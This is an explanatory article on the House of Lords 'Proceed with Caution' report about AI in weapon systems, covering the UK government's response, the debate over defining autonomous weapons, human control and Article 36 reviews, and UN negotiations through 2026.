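# "Proceed with Caution": the 2023 House of Lords report on AI in weapon systems and the UK government's response

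## The committee, its inquiry and the policy it examined

*Proceed with Caution: Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems* is the report of a select committee of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament. The committee published it on 1 December 2023, after an inquiry of about ten months. The report mainly covers autonomous weapon systems, which can carry out critical functions, such as selecting and attacking targets, with little or no human intervention. In their own summary, UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), the members began by asking the government to press for an international agreement on autonomous weapons, lead efforts to keep AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons, adopt a working definition of an autonomous weapon, and ensure human control at every stage from design to use. They also wanted Parliament and the public to have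 more say. They did not ask the government to give up autonomous weapons. The full report has 36 conclusions and recommendations, many of them on matters such as data, testing, procurement and pay.

### How the inquiry came about

The House of Lords sets up a special inquiry committee to examine a single subject for about a year, whereas many of its other select committees continue from one year to the next. Since 2012 it has usually appointed four special inquiry committees in each session, on subjects proposed by members. In *New committee activity in 2023* (2022), the House of Lords Liaison Committee, which advises the House on its committee work, explained that it had chosen among 20 proposals by looking for subjects that would draw on members' expertise, cut across government departments, complement the work of House of Commons committees and fit into one year. Lord Clement-Jones, a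 Liberal Democrat who had chaired an earlier Lords inquiry into AI, proposed the use of AI in weapons. The Liaison Committee chose his subject along with horticulture, secondary education, and primary and community health care.

The House appointed the committee on 31 January 2023. Its task, under the motion reproduced in Parallel Parliament (2023), was "to consider the use of artificial intelligence in weapon systems, and to make recommendations". It could send for people and papers, appoint specialist advisers and meet outside Westminster, but it had no power over the Ministry of Defence. A select committee can make recommendations and expect a government reply, usually within two months, but it cannot compel a minister to commit to anything in that reply. Special inquiry committees are also temporary. The inquiry closed on 23 November 2023, according to UK Parliament's *AI in weapon systems*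 (2023), and the members' terms ended the same day, so the committee could not recall the minister when the government replied three months later.

Lord Lisvane chaired the committee. He sits as a crossbencher, outside the parties, and is a former Clerk of the House of Commons, its most senior official. Several of the 12 other members had held senior posts at the Ministry of Defence. Lord Browne of Ladyton was Labour's defence secretary from 2006 to 2008, and Baroness Symons of Vernham Dean was a Labour minister for defence procurement. Lord Hamilton of Epsom was armed forces minister under Margaret Thatcher and John Major. Lord Houghton of Richmond, a retired general, led the armed forces as Chief of the Defence Staff from 2013 to 2016. The other members included the Bishop of Coventry and Lord Clement-Jones. Viscount Camrose left the committee after becoming the government's minister for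 AI, and Baroness Anderson of Stoke-on-Trent left because of her duties on the Labour front bench.

Two specialists advised the committee: Muffy Calder, a computer scientist at the University of Glasgow, and Adrian Weller, who works on machine learning at Cambridge and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI. The committee heard 35 witnesses in person and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023). UK Parliament's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) lists Courtney Bowman of the software company Palantir and Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, among the witnesses on 20 April 2023. In June the committee heard Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist and a prominent critic of autonomous weapons, and an official from the UN's disarmament office. Members also visited researchers in Cambridge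 and Scotland, and the military's Permanent Joint Headquarters at Northwood.

Drone Wars UK, a group that campaigns on armed drones and had submitted evidence to the inquiry, objected to the committee's membership. It described the members as "drawn entirely from the core of the UK's political and military establishment" and said some of them seemed at times to struggle with the technology. It argued that such a panel was never likely to advise against building the weapons. The group repeated the point in *Proceed in Harmony* (2024), calling the report "hardly radical".

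The list of members partly supports this objection. When the Lords debated the report in April 2024, Lord Houghton declared advisory roles with three companies interested in military AI (Parallel Parliament, 2024). But the members also called for an international instrument that the ministry did not want, and for a prohibition on systems that could not comply with the law. Lord Hamilton told the House he had worried that his colleagues might want AI weapons "regulated out of business altogether", and he expressed doubts about the passages on humanitarian law to which he had put his name. He also wondered why the committee had heard from so many supporters of Stop Killer Robots, the international campaign for new law on these weapons. The objection is therefore stronger as a criticism of the inquiry's limits than of its independence, since nobody on the committee was likely to ask whether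 Britain should do without such weapons entirely. Drone Wars UK still judged the report a detailed critique that campaigners could use.

### The policy under examination

The committee was examining a policy less than a year old. In its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy, published in June 2022, the Ministry of Defence had announced that it would use AI "from 'back office' to battlespace". Much of that use has nothing to do with weapons. In Estonia in 2021, for instance, soldiers of the 20th Armoured Infantry Brigade tried out a machine-learning tool that sorted through complex data to speed up their planning. By the time of the Lords debate the ministry had about 250 AI projects under way or about to start.

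Alongside the strategy came a policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, with five ethical principles for AI in defence:

- **Human-centricity:** those who build and use a system must consider its effects on people, good and bad, over its whole life.
- **Responsibility:** identifiable people must answer for what a system does, and there must be a clear means by which they control it.
- **Understanding:** the people who work with a system must understand it, and its outputs, well enough for their role.
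- **Bias and harm mitigation:** those responsible must look for unintended biases and harms, and act to reduce them.
- **Reliability:** a system must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure.

Few people would dispute these five principles, but they are so general that an engineer or a commander could accept them all and still not know whether a particular weapon was acceptable. For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, the ministry added a standard called "context-appropriate human involvement". It requires people to exercise judgement over the system, but when and how they do so depends on the weapon and the setting.

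The strategy also included a five-step scale of autonomy. The ministry's descriptions are abstract, so the table pairs each with a simple example.

| Step | What the ministry means by it | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Human operated | A person does the work | A soldier steers a drone by remote control, finds a target on the video feed and fires |
| 2. Operator assistance | The system helps the operator | A tank's computer works out the range and steadies the gun, while the gunner chooses the target and shoots |
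| 3. Task autonomy | The system carries out a pre-set task once the operator starts it | A drone flies a planned route, photographs a bridge and comes home |
| 4. Conditional autonomy | The operator selects an action, which the system performs under supervision and in specified conditions | A ship's crew sets a gun to shoot down missiles that come within a certain distance, and watches it |
| 5. Highly autonomous | The system makes its own decisions within goals that people have set | A commander sends a drone to destroy tanks in an area, and the drone decides where to search and what to attack |

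Real weapons are harder to place on this scale than the table suggests, because the step depends on how a crew is using a weapon as well as on the hardware. In *AI in Weapons Systems Evidence*, a written submission to the inquiry, Breeze (2023) put two long-established systems on the bottom two steps: the American Patriot missile and Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that protects warships. Breeze reasoned that an operator decides on or authorises what they do. But Lord Hamilton pointed out in the debate that Phalanx also has a fully automated mode, in which it identifies and fires at whatever is coming towards the ship. In that mode it looks much more like step four.

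A second difficulty is that the scale gives one grade to a whole system, although, as the committee observed, a weapon may be autonomous in some critical functions and not in others. A drone might choose its own route and target and then wait for a person to approve the shot. It is unclear whether that would be step three, four or five. The ministry also did not mark any step as forbidden. Lord Clement-Jones complained in the debate that the 2022 documents acknowledged a line that machines should not cross in combat decisions, but lacked detail on where it was.

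### The law in the background

International humanitarian law limits how a ministry's forces may fight, whatever the ministry's policy. Under its central rules, attackers must distinguish soldiers and military objects from civilians and civilian objects (distinction). They must not attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the military advantage they hope to gain (proportionality). They must also take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and they may not attack enemies who have surrendered.

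None of these rules mentions AI, but they are difficult for AI to apply because they require judgement. Proportionality has no formula, and the Earl of Erroll, a crossbench peer, asked in the debate how anyone would tell a drone "how much collateral damage to allow, if any". Earl Attlee, a Conservative who had not sat on the committee, gave a more detailed example, in which a drone finds an enemy armoured battalion. The vehicles are close together in the open, without camouflage, and the crews are sitting round campfires a few hundred metres away. The officer in charge has read an intelligence summary suggesting that enemy units are losing cohesion. Attlee thought that a competent officer would see at once that these troops had given up, and that a drone with AI might not. The example is harder than he allowed, because troops who are merely resting remain lawful targets. Whether an attack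 would be lawful depends on whether these men have surrendered, and part of the evidence for that is in the intelligence summary, which the drone may never have processed.

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires states to determine, before they use a new weapon, whether it would break international law in some or all circumstances. The British call this an Article 36 review. Each state carries out its own reviews.

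States have discussed new international rules mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 UN treaty whose protocols restrict or ban particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its member states discuss autonomous weapons in a Group of Governmental Experts. As of 2023, this was the main setting in which the UN had addressed military AI of any kind, according to *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Weapons* (2023), a study from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. The group works by consensus, so in practice one state can hold up agreement.

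### The finding and the timetable

The committee's central finding was that the government's aim to be "ambitious, safe, responsible" was right in principle, but that "aspiration has not lived up to reality". It meant that the ministry had stated good principles but had not yet put them into practice, and the missing definition was one example of this.

The gap was clearest in the ministry's ability to buy and check AI. The committee found that civil service pay grades held the ministry's salaries for AI specialists to about half of what companies offered. Principles such as understanding and reliability mean little if the ministry cannot hire people who can judge a supplier's claims. The committee also reported "widespread concern" about procurement, and asked for an independent committee of experienced executives to overhaul the buying of defence AI. It wanted standards for testing autonomous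 weapons too, but conceded that it could be impossible to test one in every situation it might meet.

The Ministry of Defence conceded a good deal here, though mostly by promising to look into things. In *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), it accepted that it might not be able to compete with the private sector on pay, and promised to explore more flexible allowances and to appoint someone to lead on AI skills. It agreed that procurement needed significant change and said it would "examine options" for outside expertise, possibly an independent body. It considered its existing testing processes robust and said it would update them as necessary. Meanwhile the industry was moving quickly. Lord Mitchell, who had joined the committee in April 2023, told the House a year later that the report had mentioned the chip designer Nvidia only in a single footnote, and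 that Nvidia had since become the third most valuable company on the American stock market.

The ministry published its reply on 21 February 2024, nearly three weeks after the customary two-month deadline. The Lords debated the report and the reply on 19 April. The Earl of Minto, a defence minister, spoke for the government. Baroness Anderson, the former committee member, spoke for the Labour opposition and welcomed the report. Labour won the general election in July 2024 and inherited the questions the committee had put to the Conservative government.

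## Defining autonomous weapons and agreeing international rules

The committee wanted a definition of autonomous weapons for practical reasons. It argued that the Ministry of Defence could not make meaningful policy on such weapons, or take a full part in international talks about them, while it declined to say what they were. Other states and organisations had written flexible definitions that did not depend on any particular technology, and the committee thought Britain could do the same. Its fifth recommendation, which the Ministry of Defence reprinted in its response, offered two:

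- **Fully autonomous** weapon systems, "once activated, can identify, select, and engage targets with lethal force", and do so "without further intervention by an operator".
- **Partially autonomous** weapon systems have "varying degrees of decision-making autonomy" in their critical functions, which include identifying, classifying, intercepting and engaging targets.

Britain's earlier definition of autonomous weapons had caused problems. According to *Lords AI committee*, a commentary by Article 36, a group that campaigns on weapons law, the government had reserved the term for machines "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which the group considered science fiction. An earlier Lords committee on AI, under Lord Clement-Jones, had concluded in 2018 that the definition limited Britain's part in international discussions. Stuart Russell told the 2023 inquiry, in evidence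 published by UK Parliament, that Britain had in effect defined "the empty set", which allowed it to renounce autonomous weapons without giving up any that existed. Noam Lubell, a law professor at Essex, recalled that the United States and Britain had at times differed so much that one said it used certain systems under supervision, while the other said of the same systems that it had none and never would. By the time the 2023 committee reported, the Ministry of Defence had no operational definition.

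### Trying out the wording

Phalanx, a warship gun with a fully automated mode, is a good first test of the committee's definition. In that mode, it meets most of the wording for a fully autonomous weapon even if a sailor is standing by to stop it, because the sailor has not yet intervened. It is less clear whether it meets the "lethal force" part of the definition when it fires at a missile, since a missile has no crew and destroying one kills nobody. If "lethal" refers to the effect on the target, Phalanx is fully autonomous when it fires at a piloted aircraft but not at a missile, whereas if it refers to the power of the gun, Phalanx is fully autonomous in both cases.

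Lord Hamilton pressed this point on Verity Coyle of Amnesty International in April 2023, according to a UK Parliament transcript. Coyle wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but accepted that missile defences already operated under existing law. Hamilton replied that an attacking aircraft would have a human being in it. When Lord Lisvane suggested that she would therefore ban the gun, she answered, "If it is targeting humans, yes." A year later, the Earl of Minto, the defence minister, assured the Lords that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them, according to Hansard (2024), the official record of debates, although the Navy already had one on the wider reading of the committee's definition.

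A landmine also needs no operator once a soldier has armed it. But an ordinary mine explodes when a person or animal presses on it, which is hard to describe as identifying or selecting a target. It isn't clearly partially autonomous either, because a pressure plate makes no decisions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses a simpler test, which is whether a weapon "selects and applies force to targets without human intervention". Georgia Hinds, one of its legal advisers, told the inquiry's first session that a mine would meet this test as a very rudimentary autonomous weapon, and so would a warship's air defences. She did not consider this a flaw, because the ICRC is concerned with any weapon whose user does not choose, or know exactly, what it will strike, when and where. It therefore proposes general limits on this broad category, and bans only for weapons within it that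 are unpredictable or designed to attack people.

In the Lords debate, Earl Attlee pointed out that both sides in Ukraine jam the signals between drones and their operators. This suggests a harder case, in which a drone normally waits for its operator to approve a target but picks its own if it loses the link. It would behave like a partially autonomous weapon until the jamming began and like a fully autonomous one afterwards. The committee's definition depends on what a system "can" do, so on a literal reading the drone is fully autonomous from take-off, even if the link never fails.

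The same word causes difficulty when a weapon's autonomous mode is switched off. Coyle's example was the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone with autonomous functions that its users can turn on and off. Russell, who had kept copies of the advertisements, said that the Kargu had been advertised as making autonomous hits on human targets, and that Turkey's ambassador later denied it had ever been autonomous. Alexander Blanchard of the Alan Turing Institute told the committee that a UN report had identified the Kargu-2 as the first autonomous weapon used, but that it was unclear whether anyone had used it in that mode. Under the committee's wording, a Kargu-2 with the mode off would still be fully autonomous, whether an operator could restore the mode by pressing a button or engineers had removed the software and hardware it needs. That seems sensible in the first case but much less so in the second.

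"Varying degrees" has the opposite problem, because it sets no lower limit. A gunsight that identifies vehicles but leaves every other step to the gunner has some autonomy in identification. So do radar-homing missiles from the 1980s, and Lubell warned that many current definitions would include them. The phrase sets no upper limit either, since complete autonomy is also a degree of autonomy. "Lethal" excludes weapons that do not kill, although Coyle thought a swarm of machines that immobilised people and kept them under surveillance could be highly oppressive.

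A working definition is still possible. Lord Lisvane told the trade publication Naval Technology that there would have to be agreement on how to amend one if something wholly unforeseen appeared. Lord Browne told the House that even a provisional definition would show what the government currently thought. But the committee's text needed more work than its members tended to admit.

### Why the ministry refused

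The Ministry of Defence said it respected the committee's argument but did not intend to adopt "an official or operative definition" at that time. It gave four reasons, and the committee's members and witnesses had an answer to each.

The ministry held that existing law is enough, because humanitarian law already forbids the irresponsible and unethical outcomes that worried the committee. Minto added that a definition would not strengthen the lawful use of these weapons. Russell thought this confused two questions. A weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law is already unlawful, but there may be reasons to ban one that can. His own reason was that a small group could launch tens of thousands of autonomous weapons, because they need no individual pilots. He imagined that small ones might cost as little as a landmine, about £6. Humanitarian law governs how forces fight, and does much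 less to limit how many weapons factories make or who acquires them. Russell said that, on the ministry's reasoning, the world would need no new arms control treaties.

The ministry saw a "strong tendency" in international discussions to treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty prohibiting certain systems. It accepted that the committee did not intend this, but said the tendency threatened British defence interests at the worst possible time, given Russia's war in Ukraine. Russell asked why Britain opposed a binding ban on weapons it said it would never use. In the debate, Clement-Jones asked the minister, Minto, to explain how new law would threaten defence interests. Minto was short of time and promised to write to him.

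The American case is a problem for the ministry's position. As Browne had reminded witnesses, the US Department of Defense has a definition, as do NATO and the ICRC, yet the United States has still resisted a treaty. A definition makes a ban easier to draft, but a government that has one can still refuse to sign the ban.

The ministry objected that the committee's definitions were based on what a system might do at one point in its life and ignored the controls that people apply at other points. A weapon prevented from acting autonomously in practice could then be banned because of its underlying potential. This is the ministry's best argument, as the switched-off drone shows. But arms inspectors also have to worry about a weapon's potential. Russell described the risk that a manufacturer would wait for the inspectors to leave and then reprogramme every device. His remedy was to require a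 physical gap between the onboard computer and the firing circuit in weapons meant for human pilots. A definition could exclude weapons built this way. The ministry's objection is therefore an argument against the word "can" in this definition, and a much weaker argument against having a definition at all.

The ministry expected hostile states to use legal instruments to constrain responsible countries while developing dangerous systems themselves. Mariarosaria Taddeo, a philosopher at the Oxford Internet Institute, by contrast, told the committee that states had set "almost sci-fi requirements" for calling a weapon autonomous, which left them free to build and test such weapons under another name. She wanted a realistic, scientifically grounded definition that countries could agree on. Russell added that if autonomous weapons could decide a war, Britain's policy amounted to "military suicide",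 because it renounced them while insisting that its enemies be allowed to have them. His remark is partly unfair to the ministry because Britain had not renounced every weapon that other countries would call autonomous, although the government could not easily say so without explaining what it had renounced.

Lord Browne complained more broadly that ministers could hardly regulate something they had no words for. He compared the task to making a suit for a man "whose measurements are shrouded in secrecy". The government apparently relied on NATO's definition of "autonomous", but he noted that this left terms such as "goals" and "parameters" undefined.

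The refusal had some support outside the ministry. Attlee, who agreed with both the report and the government's position, said he was "relaxed" about it, because a definition might exclude unanticipated developments. Lubell had given the committee similar advice at its first session. He thought the technology was changing too fast for a hard definition, and that the emphasis on autonomy distracted from AI, which can do as much harm by picking a target for an ordinary fighter jet. He preferred clarifying the rules that apply to all weapons. Browne replied that legislators had to start somewhere, and Lubell accepted that a treaty on a particular category of weapons would have to define it. His advice therefore better suits a government that wants no new treaty.

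Baroness Anderson, speaking for Labour, sought a compromise. She accepted that a narrow definition might have legal pitfalls, but thought that having no agreed definition must make conversations with allies and industry harder. She asked whether the minister would consider "an agreed framework" instead if he found a definition unhelpful. Such a framework might have let Britain and its allies describe types of system and the controls each required, without drawing a single line between autonomous weapons and other systems. Minto did not take up the suggestion in his speech.

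### The call for an international instrument

In recommendation 25, the committee called for the "swift agreement of an effective international instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. It wanted states to agree on what a system must do to comply with humanitarian law, with human moral agency at the centre, and to prohibit systems that could not comply. It asked the government to lead the effort but did not insist on a treaty. Lisvane told the House that the outcome could be a binding treaty or non-binding measures that clarified existing law.

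The prohibition would have added little by itself, since humanitarian law already rules out weapons that nobody can use lawfully. The shared criteria would have been new. At present each state judges its own weapons, so two states could examine the same drone and reach opposite conclusions.

The ministry's written reply was mild, and a reader could have taken it as polite agreement. The ministry called humanitarian law an effective and proven framework but did not say it opposed the recommendation. It also listed British contributions to the talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In March 2023 Britain co-sponsored draft articles on preventing weapons that by their nature could not comply with the law. In May it joined 51 other states in a statement on human involvement and accountability. In November it joined the consensus on a new mandate for the Convention's expert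 group, to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature".

Two months later Minto said the government did not support the call for swift agreement, which "would be a gift to our adversaries". He argued, as the ministry had when opposing a definition, that states which ignored the law would exploit an agreement to restrain those that obeyed it. In the written response, that warning had appeared under recommendation 5 but not under recommendation 25.

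Others in the debate doubted that an agreement was possible. Hamilton was "absolutely certain that nothing whatever is going to happen", and said the committee had received clear evidence that states did not agree on tightening humanitarian law. Attlee thought a country fighting for survival would have to let its drones choose targets if they were jammed, unless a treaty forbade it, and that such a treaty would be hard to negotiate. Lord Stevens of Birmingham, a crossbencher, preferred to build on a 2023 political declaration on military AI that more than 50 countries had endorsed, including Britain and the United States but not Russia or China. Russell had told the committee that almost all the requirements in the American declaration of February 2023 "apply equally well to the manufacture and sale of sandwiches", apart from its passage on nuclear weapons.

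### From the first UN resolution to the 2026 review conference

In November 2023 the UN held its first vote on a resolution about autonomous weapons, which Britain supported. Clement-Jones later asked in the debate whether the government would also back the call by the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC for a binding instrument by 2026. Meanwhile the expert group worked on a draft under a Dutch chair. In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 countries, that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 countries held that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a tally by researchers linked to the Stop Killer Robots campaign.

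On 5 September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The ministry had predicted that a definition would become such a step, but Britain's refusal to write its own did not prevent this one.

In October, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee at the Convention's review conference, proposed 15 days of negotiation in 2027 and another 15 in 2028 to produce a draft protocol. Seven countries from several regions had wanted to finish a year earlier. On 29 October, 163 countries voted in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, for a resolution urging the Convention's members to advance to negotiations. Only the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted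 against, and nine countries abstained, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). The Convention had not produced a new protocol since 2003, which Løvold attributed partly to its practice of consensus.

If a treaty would be a gift to Britain's adversaries, as Minto argued, it is odd that Russia and North Korea voted against negotiating one. A state that planned to sign and then cheat would have reason to encourage the talks. The two countries' opposition does support a different worry, that the countries most likely to misuse these weapons would stay outside any treaty and leave its members at a disadvantage. The Earl of Erroll had raised that possibility in the Lords, citing the ban on cluster munitions, which several major military powers never joined.

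The review conference met in Geneva from 16 November. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, urged delegates by video to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026). Nearly 100 countries favoured negotiating a legally binding ban on fully autonomous weapons, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026), but the United States and others opposed a specific mandate for one. The delegates finished in the early hours of 21 November. They committed to developing rules by 2028, in an agreement that Russian opposition had weakened, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They left open whether the rules would be legally binding (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more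 talks*, 2026). Switzerland's foreign ministry welcomed the mandate to begin drafting an instrument as a significant step forward, while Stop Killer Robots called the result the lowest common denominator.

No new law exists, so Hamilton's forecast has so far held on the point that mattered most to him. It was otherwise too sweeping, because in two and a half years states went from discussing possible elements of an instrument to agreeing a text that defines the weapons and a deadline for drafting rules.

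Britain's position has changed less. It was not among the five countries that opposed the October resolution, but it may have abstained or not voted rather than voted in favour. It also did not block the November mandate, which any member could have done under the consensus rule. Like the mandate Britain accepted in 2023, the November mandate allowed work on an instrument without deciding its legal force. The September text does not by itself give the Ministry of Defence the operational definition that the committee asked for, because a government can accept a description of these weapons as a basis for talks without adopting it in its own policy.

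## Human control of weapons, including nuclear weapons

In April 2024, the Earl of Minto defended the refusal to define autonomous weapons, telling the Lords that the key safeguard was human involvement throughout a system's life, not "a definition or document". But the ministry did not say how much human involvement a weapon needs.

The ministry uses two similar phrases, "meaningful human control" and "context-appropriate human involvement". Meaningful human control means that a person understands and influences a weapon enough to be responsible for its effects. Context-appropriate human involvement, the ministry's own standard, does not specify when or how people exercise their judgement. Someone can be involved without having control. According to Hansard, Baroness Hodgson, who sat on the committee, cited reports that people in Gaza spent 20 seconds considering each target picked out by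 an AI system called Lavender. If those reports are right, a person took part in every decision but had little chance of finding out whether the machine was wrong. A crew that sets a gun to fire only at missiles, over empty sea, for ten minutes has a good deal of control even though nobody approves each shot.

In its response, the Ministry of Defence referred to meaningful human control "exercised through context-appropriate human involvement". Minto promised the Lords context-appropriate involvement "and, therefore, meaningful human control". This conclusion follows only if involvement must give people enough control to count as appropriate, and somebody would still have to decide how much control is enough.

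### What the committee asked for

| Subject | What the committee wanted | What the ministry answered |
|---|---|---|
| Control (recommendations 11, 21 and 24) | Human control from design to deployment, above all in selecting and attacking targets, and enough of it to comply with humanitarian law | It agreed, but said controls would vary with the weapon and the context |
| Operators (12) | Training in how a system works, its limits and the law, so that operators have the confidence and capacity to override it | It agreed, but said operators need less technical knowledge than engineers. It was exploring licences and regular recertification |
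| Testing (9) | Standards covering data quality, the interaction of people and machines, transparency and resilience | It would review its policies and standards, and update them as necessary |
| Legal review (22) | Proof to Parliament that Article 36 reviews work for weapons that keep learning, with thresholds for a new review | It said reviews were already iterative and would need to adapt |

The committee did not set a minimum level of control either. It listed factors to consider in setting one, such as the system's complexity and transparency, its operators' training, and where, when and for how long they deploy it. In the summary published by UK Parliament, the committee left setting the minimum to the ministry. It asked for "sufficient levels" of control without saying what would be sufficient, which made it easy for the ministry to agree.

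The ministry did not take up the committee's point about training operators to override a system. An operator who watches a drone circle for 20 minutes can learn to notice when it has mistaken a tractor for a tank, but an operator whose gun is firing at a missile has only seconds, and training cannot change that. The gun operator's one real chance to override the machine comes earlier, when deciding whether to switch on the automatic mode, so training should concentrate on that decision.

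Lord Lisvane complained in the debate that the ministry had given no detail on how it would create testing standards. He was right, although the ministry did make one useful commitment, to assess people and AI as a team, along with the training and precautions around them. A model that recognises targets well in a laboratory may do badly if its operators accept everything it suggests. The ministry also acknowledged that engineers might have to retrain and retest a model for a new setting. The committee had also wanted a comparison between autonomous weapons and the fallible people who operate ordinary ones. An autonomous weapon's error rate of 2 percent is hard to judge without knowing whether a human crew makes mistakes in 1 percent of cases or in 10 percent.

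### Before, during and after use

The ministry described control as a series of layers. Before anyone uses a weapon, people write policy, manage risks, test the system and train its operators. During use, they follow targeting procedures, set the system's limits and monitor its performance. Afterwards, they file reports, carry out investigations and update the system. In the ministry's view, humans are involved wherever authorised and qualified people use their judgement to influence, direct or limit what a system does, including people who work far from the unit that deploys it.

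Much of this applies to any weapon. A gunner cannot call back a shell, so control over artillery also depends on decisions people make before firing. But the gunner has chosen where the shell will land, while the user of an autonomous weapon may leave that choice to the machine. The layers also serve different purposes. An engineer who chooses the training data influences every later attack but knows nothing about the places where those attacks will happen. An investigation may establish who was at fault and prevent a repetition, but it cannot protect the people already hit.

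A speaker at one of the committee's hearings suggested that autonomous weapons would be permissible as long as some relevant human control remained "somewhere in the system", according to a UK Parliament transcript. The suggestion is plausible for the speaker's example of a ship defending itself. The ministry likewise thought that an engagement at sea, or a high-speed air defence system, might justify more autonomy than a complex urban environment.

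There are good reasons for that contrast. A briefing from POST, Parliament's science and technology office, explained that automatic air defences can react faster than a human operator, and cited an estimate that 89 countries use them. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers six kilometres in 20 seconds, and one flying three times as fast does so in less than seven. Few other objects over open sea behave like an incoming missile. In a city, a man with a rifle may be a soldier, a policeman or someone about to surrender, and there is often time for a person to check.

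However, the contrast only shows which of the two settings needs more control, not how much control each needs. It is consistent with requiring a person to approve every shot in a city, and also with letting a drone choose its own targets there once a commander has marked out a few streets. The ministry did call one requirement "immutable", that a weapon's effects be lawful and ethical, but this covers results and specifies little about the control needed to achieve them.

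The minimum level of human control could vary by class of weapon. For each class, the ministry could state the largest area and longest time a weapon may search without contact with its operator, the kinds of target it may attack, and who must be able to recall it. These limits would also help with accountability. The ministry agreed with the committee that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine, and said its chain of command and rules of engagement already assign it to people. But an officer can be formally responsible for an attack he could not have foreseen or stopped.

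### The legal review of a weapon that learns

An Article 36 review is hardest to apply when the weapon changes after the lawyers have seen it. Suppose they approve a drone that recognises three types of tank. Improving its camera later probably raises no new legal question, but training it to recognise trucks raises a serious one, because civilians drive trucks too. The ministry said that a new review "would be appropriate" if an update made "material changes to the nature" of a system. That wording would probably cover the trucks, but it does not specify how large a change in the drone's error rate would be material.

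The drone might also keep learning in the field, adjusting itself after each flight. Its behaviour may then drift a little every day without anyone issuing an update and without any single change looking material. The ministry recognised the problem of "evolved behaviour" and said it was working on it with experts and allies. It did not set the thresholds that the committee had asked for, or commit to proving to Parliament that its reviews were adequate for such systems.

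One workable threshold for calling in lawyers would be a rise in the number of civilian vehicles the drone mistakes for military ones when tested on the same images every week. A simpler rule would forbid weapons from learning in the field, so that each new version had to go through a review. That would make the ministry somewhat slower to adapt, particularly against an enemy that repainted or disguised its vehicles every few days.

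### Earl Attlee's two drones

Earl Attlee's example of the parked battalion supports keeping a person in charge only if that person has information the machine lacks, and the time and authority to refuse an attack. The officer in the example does better than the drone because he has all three. If his screen showed only the words "armoured battalion" and a confidence score, he could still approve or reject the attack, but he would have no more information than the drone. The example therefore supports rules about what operators must be able to see and know, as well as a rule that they must approve attacks.

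In Attlee's other drone example, jamming has cut the drone's link, and its owner must let it act alone or risk losing the war. Lord Clement-Jones thought Attlee had "in a sense argued against himself" by describing what an AI might get wrong and then predicting that armies would have to rely on it. The two points are compatible, since an army may badly need a weapon even if it will sometimes attack men who have surrendered.

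Jamming removes most of the control available while a drone is in use, but any limits the commander set before launch still apply. He might have restricted it to attacking armoured vehicles in one valley for half an hour. Restricting it to moving vehicles as well would have spared the parked battalion, but would let the enemy protect its tanks by stopping them. If the battalion surrendered ten minutes after the jamming began, nobody could call off the drone.

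Jamming may also defeat limits set in advance. On 7 May 2026, two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility hit one in Latvia, according to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. One theory in the Latvian military was that the drones had locked on to the wrong facility by themselves, perhaps after jamming disrupted their navigation. If so, programming them to stay within a certain area would have done little to prevent the strike, because they could not determine their location.

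Later that month Al Carns, the armed forces minister in the Labour government, took a position close to Attlee's. He told the newspaper that there must always be a human in the loop, but that Britain needed "the ability to take the human out of the loop when required", because its adversaries would not care about having one. He added that some British missiles could already fly forward, identify targets and strike them. He insisted that his views were consistent with government policy.

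In 2024 the government told the UN that it had no fully autonomous weapons, which it defined as weapons "without context-appropriate human involvement" or outside human responsibility. Under this definition, a jammed drone that picks its own target is not fully autonomous if the ministry considers the limits set before launch appropriate. Because the definition sets no minimum level of human control, it is hard to think of a useful weapon that the ministry would have to put in the forbidden category. Jessica Dorsey, a law professor at Utrecht, warned that removing people from targeting decisions could put significant pressure on the law governing responsibility and the protection of civilians. By February 2026 the government had begun reviewing its regulations for uncrewed and autonomous systems to make them "fit for the current era of threat".

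### The Digital Targeting Web

The same question arises with the Digital Targeting Web, which is meant to connect the sensors that find targets, the people who decide what to do about them, and the weapons. In its 2025 defence review, the government promised the project more than £1 billion, with a first working version due in 2026 and fuller delivery in 2027, according to *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, a paper from the defence think tank RUSI. An air vice-marshal told Janes in March 2026 that the Commando Force had tested an early version in Norway.

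In November 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported on ministry papers that described targeting under this system as "autonomous by default, human by exception". The phrase seems hard to reconcile with what ministers had told Parliament, but much depends on which tasks it refers to. Targeting includes collecting images, matching them with other intelligence, ranking targets, choosing a weapon and approving the attack. Few would object if computers sort images by default and people handle the unclear ones. But if the attack goes ahead unless somebody intervenes, the ministry has reversed the usual meaning of human approval, because an operator who is busy, asleep or cut off counts as having agreed.

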